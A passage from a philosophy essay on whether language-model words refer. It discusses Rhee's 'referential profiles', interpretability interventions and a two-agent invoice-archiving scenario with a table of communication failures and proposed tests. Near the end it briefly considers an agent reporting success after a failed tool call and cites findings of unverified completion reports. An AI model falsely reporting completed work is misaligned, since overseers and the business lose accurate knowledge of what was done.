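In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee (2026) proposes a different description of what a model inherits. Rhee accepts that reference can pass through text but objects to picturing it as a hook between one word and one thing. "Paris" may call up the capital of France, the Louvre or the attacks of 2015, and a speaker must also be able to tell the French city from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls the whole structure a referential profile. It contains the ways speakers identify and describe the thing, distinguish it from others, draw conclusions about it and correct one another, along with the feelings and purposes that go with talking about it. No speaker uses all of a profile at once, and two speakers with different profiles can still refer to the same city.

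Rhee thinks a language model can acquire a derivative version of such profiles, because training turns the traces they leave in text into numerical relations. The argument relies on the standard training rule, in which the model scores every token v in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities p(v), and compares them with the token that came next. The error signal for each score is p(v) − 1 for the right token and p(v) for every other token.

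Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" a model gives "France" a probability of 0.6, "Texas" 0.3 and "fashion" 0.1. The signals are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its signal, so "France" goes up and the others go down, "Texas" with three times the force of "fashion". Over many contexts, such adjustments separate the profile of the French city from that of the Texan one. But the calculation doesn't involve France itself. If every text had named the wrong country, the model would have learned the mistake just as efficiently by the same rule. The calculation explains how a profile gets into the model, but the link to the actual city must still come from the people who wrote the texts, as Rhee accepts.

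Rhee's evidence comes from experiments by other researchers:

- Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model kept turning to the bridge in its answers.
- A 2022 study of the model BERT found "knowledge neurons" that contribute to particular facts, such as which city is the capital of a country, across different wordings. The researchers also explored changing or erasing facts by editing these neurons.
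- A 2026 study found directions in a model's internal states that correspond to emotion concepts and affect its behaviour when researchers steer along them.

These experiments go beyond correlation, because the researchers intervened and the output changed. They are good evidence that models have organised structures for particular topics and facts, but weaker evidence that those structures refer. Amplifying a feature can't show whether it stands for the Golden Gate Bridge or for a way of talking about the bridge, because the effect on the model's output would be the same. Rhee draws a stronger conclusion, calling the evidence "indirect but powerful" and a strong reason to say that models have their own, non-human kind of reference.

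Another finding suggests that the profiles are patchier than Rhee's description implies. According to van Duijn and colleagues, models that have learned a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other. A model may name a film star's mother correctly, yet fail to name the star when asked about the mother's famous child. It reverses the fact easily when the text it is given contains that fact. For Frege, an identity was informative because it let a thinker connect two ways of picking out one object. In these models, the connection in the weights may run in only one direction.

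Most of what Rhee puts into a profile, such as corrections, inferences and suitable ways to continue, is what a use theorist would call use, and Rhee cites the later Wittgenstein as a forerunner. A referentialist can accept profiles as an account of how a speaker or model keeps track of a referent. But profiles can't replace the referent, because two different profiles can converge on the same city only if there is one city that both are about.

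### "Archive the March invoices"

If these disputes ended with agreement that a model's words refer, how much would that tell an engineer about two agents that work together? Suppose a planning agent sends the message "archive the March invoices" to a second agent, which can call a tool that moves files. Of the 120 invoices in the folder, 40 are dated March, but six of those are for work done in February. Another five are dated April but are for work done in March. The firm has told the planner to close the accounts for March's work, so the right files are the 34 March-dated invoices for that month's work and the five from April, or 39 in all.

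The job can go wrong in at least three ways:

| Failure | Files the receiver picks out | How it takes the message | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong files | the 40 dated March | as an order | archives all 40 | 34 correct, 6 archived by mistake, 5 left behind |
| Order read as a report | the right 39 | as news that the planner is archiving them | updates its notes | nothing moves |
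| Order not carried out | the right 39 | as an order | makes no tool call, or makes one that fails | nothing moves |

When one agent orders another to move invoices, the order can fail in several ways, but only picking out the wrong files is a failure of reference. The receiver might instead read the order as a report if the two agents share a log where each also posts short notes about its own work. It would then know which invoices the message is about but mistake the message's force. If the receiver understands the order but doesn't carry it out, communication has succeeded and the problem lies elsewhere, such as in its permission to move files.

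Theories of borrowed reference can't easily settle even the failure of reference. "March" and "invoices" each have the same history and stand for the same thing in both readings. The readings differ over whether March is when the invoices were dated or when the work was done. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the words alone don't determine which files the phrase picks out, but it doesn't follow that the planner needs an intention. The firm's instructions determine which files are right, much as the original speaker's intention settled the meaning of Sita's second-hand report.

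The dispute matters more if the planner decides by itself to tidy the folder and no instruction settles which invoices it meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say there is no fact about which ones it meant. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account there might be such a fact, if the message came from a state in the planner that training selected for tracking when work was done. An engineer who can't inspect such states could still see what the planner accepts as a finished job. If it rejects the 40 files and asks for the five from April, that is good evidence of what the order was for.

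### Telling the failures apart

Checking the folder afterwards doesn't show whether the receiver read the order as a report or just didn't carry it out, since no file moves in either case. The check can also miss a failure of reference. If the folder happened to contain only the right 39 invoices, a receiver that archived everything in it would seem to have understood the phrase even if it hadn't.

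Asking the receiver what it understood is also an unreliable test. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a gap between answering questions about what other people believe and acting on the answers. One explanation they consider is that models use the relevant knowledge only when the context looks like a test of it, so an explicit question may prompt a model to use knowledge it would not have used on its own. A receiver could therefore list the right 39 files when asked and still send the tool the 40 files with March dates.

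A better test changes one thing at a time and watches the tool calls, as Lowe and colleagues did with the messages between their networks:

- Replace "March" with "April". If the message determines which files the receiver picks out, the list it sends to the tool should change.
- Replace the order with "I have archived the March invoices". A receiver that distinguishes orders from reports should not archive them again, though it might check.
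- Keep the order and make the tool return an error. The receiver should try again or report the failure. If it reports success, it has failed to carry out the order and has also sent a false report.

The last of these is a practical concern. Van Duijn and colleagues list unverified reports of completed work among the few findings about what agents register of their own activity. They rate the overall evidence about language-model agents in interaction as sparse. Their table has no behavioural evidence from agents on linguistic understanding, although models on their own have been tested many times. They also know of no study that tests whether acting through tools changes the representations a model learned from text.

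Coordination games are the most relevant case for engineers. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give one another only limited hints. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a case in which language-model agents failed to coordinate until designers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking, after which they played reasonably well. The improvement came from the software around the model, so it doesn't show that the model's words had gained new referents. For van Duijn and colleagues, the decisive experiment would be to alter an agent's internal representation of another player's beliefs during a game and see whether its moves change, but they know of no one who has done this.

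The software around the model also makes it harder to say what does the referring. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content of an agent's states belongs to the base model, a planning module or the whole loop of model and tools. In the invoice example, the receiver might send the tool a search for dates from 1 to 31 March, and the database would then select the files. An engineer can read the search and correct the mistake in it without settling what the model's vectors represent.

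*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) would deny that any of this counts as meaning, because it holds that the significance of a computational representation depends entirely on how people interpret and use it. That seems too strong for agents with tools, since they move the invoices overnight even if nobody reads their messages. The paper is right about the standard of success, though, because whether the agent has archived the correct files depends on how the firm keeps its accounts.

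The planner could avoid the ambiguity by sending a list of files instead of a phrase. A string of 120 bits is enough for 120 numbered invoices, with a 1 for each file to archive and a 0 for each file to leave. Like the ten-bit message about crate 17, the string works because both agents have the same numbering. But a receiver that took it as a record of files already archived would still leave all 39 where they are.
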